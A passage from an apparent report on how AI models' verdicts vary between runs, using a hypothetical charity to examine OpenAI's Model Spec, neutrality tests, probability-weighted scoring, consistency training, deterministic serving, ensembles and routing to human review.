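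Another OpenAI rule is to apply the same standards in similar cases. In OpenAI's example, two students hand in identical proofs, and Mike gets 5 out of 5 while Maria gets 4.5. OpenAI counts this as a violation because only the name differs, but chance could produce the same result. Suppose a model gives this proof a 5 in 80% of runs and a 4.5 in 20%, whatever the name. With one run per student, the scores would differ 32% of the time, and Maria's would be the lower one in half of those cases. A tester would therefore see apparent bias against Maria 16% of the time, even though the model had none. Maria could reasonably object in either case, but bias and random variation need different remedies.

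OpenAI has since updated the Spec and published a reorganized version on 29 October 2026. The new Spec rests on five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Another value, human agency, means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, lists support for users' own understanding and decisions among the new principles.

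These values favour an answer that sets out the evidence, but they don't rule out a verdict. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. A donor who types "Is Harbour Aid trustworthy?" could be asking the model to take a side or to help them form a view, so either kind of answer could comply.

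Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Spec with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 examples are probably still a reasonable guide to what OpenAI wants, although the company has dropped most of its detailed style rules. A passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new version warns against the model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model can raise considerations the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as a choice already made. Mowshowitz's main new criticism, which matters for a difficult case like Harbour Aid, is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

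OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An unstable verdict is a limit that a donor would want to know about. But Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement where instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. That could add another kind of variance, because the model might decide differently in each run whether to give a verdict. If it gave a verdict in 50% of runs, evidence alone in 30% and a refusal in 20%, two donors asking the same question would get different kinds of answer 62% of the time. A developer that wants similar charities to get similar treatment would have to test for this as well as for flips between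 "yes" and "no".

Developers' published tests of political neutrality, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2025, mostly don't measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary between runs. OpenAI graded answers to about 500 prompts for five faults, one of which was refusing to engage with a political question. Anthropic gave models paired requests from opposing political sides and reported the share of pairs that each model handled even-handedly. These headline scores are averages over many prompts. A model could score 95% because the same 5% of pairs fail every time, which would suggest a persistent bias on particular topics, or because every pair fails in one run out of 20, which would be mostly noise.

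### Ways to make verdicts steadier

When a model scores something, a provider can use the whole distribution of possible scores instead of sampling one. TrustJudge, a 2025 method for models that score or compare texts, does this. Suppose a model about to rate Harbour Aid out of 10 has a 10% probability of giving a 5, 20% a 6, 35% a 7, 25% an 8 and 10% a 9. A sampled rating would be 7 or more in 70% of runs, so a website with a cut-off of 7 would have a flip rate of 0.42. TrustJudge-style scoring multiplies each rating by its probability and adds the results, which gives 7.05 every time.

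For comparisons between two options, TrustJudge can combine the probabilities from both orders of presentation. If Harbour Aid beats a rival with 70% probability when it is listed first and 40% when it is listed second, the average is 55%. Averaging partly cancels the advantage of being listed first.

The calculation needs access to token probabilities, which a hosted service may not provide. Its result also depends on what the model has already written. If the reasoning in a run focused on the complaint, the calculation might give 6.2, so a provider would still have to average over several chains of reasoning. The problem with cut-offs also remains, since a charity would always get the label at 7.05 and never at 6.95.

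Developers can train a model to give consistent verdicts, so that the provider pays for the repeated runs once instead of for every question. In a simple version, the developer samples a group of answers to the same question and rewards each answer for agreeing with the others. On Harbour Aid, a favourable answer would agree with about 60% of the others and an unfavourable one with about 40%. Training would make favourable answers more common, which would raise their reward further, until the model nearly always gave a favourable verdict. This has the same drawbacks as taking a majority vote. If the split started at 51/49, random variation in the first few groups could decide which verdict the model settled on.

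A developer could avoid much of this by rewarding agreement on something other than the verdict. For example, it could reward the model when every run mentions the audits and the complaint and calls the case close. The answers would then be consistent without overstating the model's certainty. The reward would also have to depend on factual accuracy, or the model could learn to repeat the same error in every run.

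Deterministic serving makes identical requests produce identical answers without changing the model. Apart from the loss of speed, its main drawback is that a donor who asks again no longer gets a different verdict as a warning. It also spreads any mistake to everyone, a danger illustrated by the single-vendor hiring data. A charity might also be able to exploit it by making small changes to its website until the verdict was favourable. With sampling, a lucky edit might raise the share of favourable verdicts from 60% to 65%, but with deterministic serving it could change the verdict for every donor who asked the same question.

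Determinism is very useful for handling complaints. If Harbour Aid sends in a screenshot, the provider needs to reproduce that answer and find out what went wrong. The provider can do this without giving everyone the same answer. It can draw a fresh seed for each donor and store it with the model version and any pages the model retrieved. If the software avoids rounding differences, an engineer could later recreate the exact run.

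A different approach, called *opinion fuzzing*, is to ask several models the same question in several wordings and from several simulated viewpoints, then study how the answers differ. Four models, five wordings, four viewpoints and five runs of each combination would give 400 answers for less than $4 at late-2025 prices. Suppose the answers are 90% favourable when a model takes the viewpoint of an accountant, and 30% favourable when it takes that of someone who once complained to a charity. That would suggest that the disagreement is over standards, which is more useful for a donor to know than that 60% of all answers were favourable.

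AI forecasters already use simpler versions of this. In a survey of prize winners from a late-2024 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, 76% had called a model repeatedly and taken the median or mean. The top performer ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. Forecasters can check that averaging helps because they eventually learn whether an event happened, but a verdict about Harbour Aid can't be checked this way because nobody announces the correct answer.

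Adding models also helps less than one might expect, because models learn from much of the same text and share many mistakes. If m models have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their average error is this fraction of a single model's:

1/m + (1 − 1/m) × ρ

With four models and a correlation of 0.5, the fraction is 0.625, and adding more models would never bring it below 0.5. Simulated viewpoints have the further weakness that a model's imitation of a disappointed donor may not resemble what real disappointed donors think.

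### Stakes, parties and readers

Higher stakes strengthen the case for withholding a verdict. Suppose that a $500,000 grant depends on the answer in the earlier scoring example, so a wrong hedged verdict loses 2 points and a wrong flat one loses 10. At a 60% chance of being right, a hedged verdict earns 1 point on average, a flat one loses 1.6, and giving no verdict earns 2. Withholding the verdict remains the best choice until the chance of being right reaches 80%. Under OpenAI's 2025 guidance, an assistant should likewise be more cautious and state its uncertainty more explicitly when a wrong answer could cause serious harm. A foundation would still want the evidence, so the assistant should discuss the charity even if it withholds a verdict. For a $10 gift, a brief and clearly hedged verdict may be enough.

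The right approach depends partly on who is being judged, because that affects both the evidence available to the model and the harm a wrong verdict does. If a landlord asks whether a prospective tenant is honest, the model should normally give no verdict, since it probably has no good evidence and the tenant may never learn of the answer. A senator's votes and statements are public, and voters can reasonably expect the model to discuss them frankly. Voters should usually judge the senator's honesty for themselves, but if a court has convicted the senator of fraud, the answer should state that plainly. A charity that asks for money invites scrutiny, and a verdict on it is easier to defend when nearly all runs agree and good reasons support it.

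People can read a hedge and decide how seriously to take it, but software usually can't. If a model has to give a grant-making system a "yes" or "no", it can't include any qualifications. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI tells its models to follow instructions without comment when they transform text, for example by translating it, and the output goes straight into software. A verdict requested in the same way would lose its qualifications, and no person would be there to notice.

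An automated system should therefore require more than a verdict. It could run the model 20 times on each charity and send the file to a person whenever at least four runs disagree with the rest. It would send Harbour Aid's file about 98% of the time, and that of the charity with the 95/5 split only about 2% of the time. This rule would miss the charity with no public record, because the model gives it a negative verdict in every run, so the system would also have to check that the model had found some evidence.
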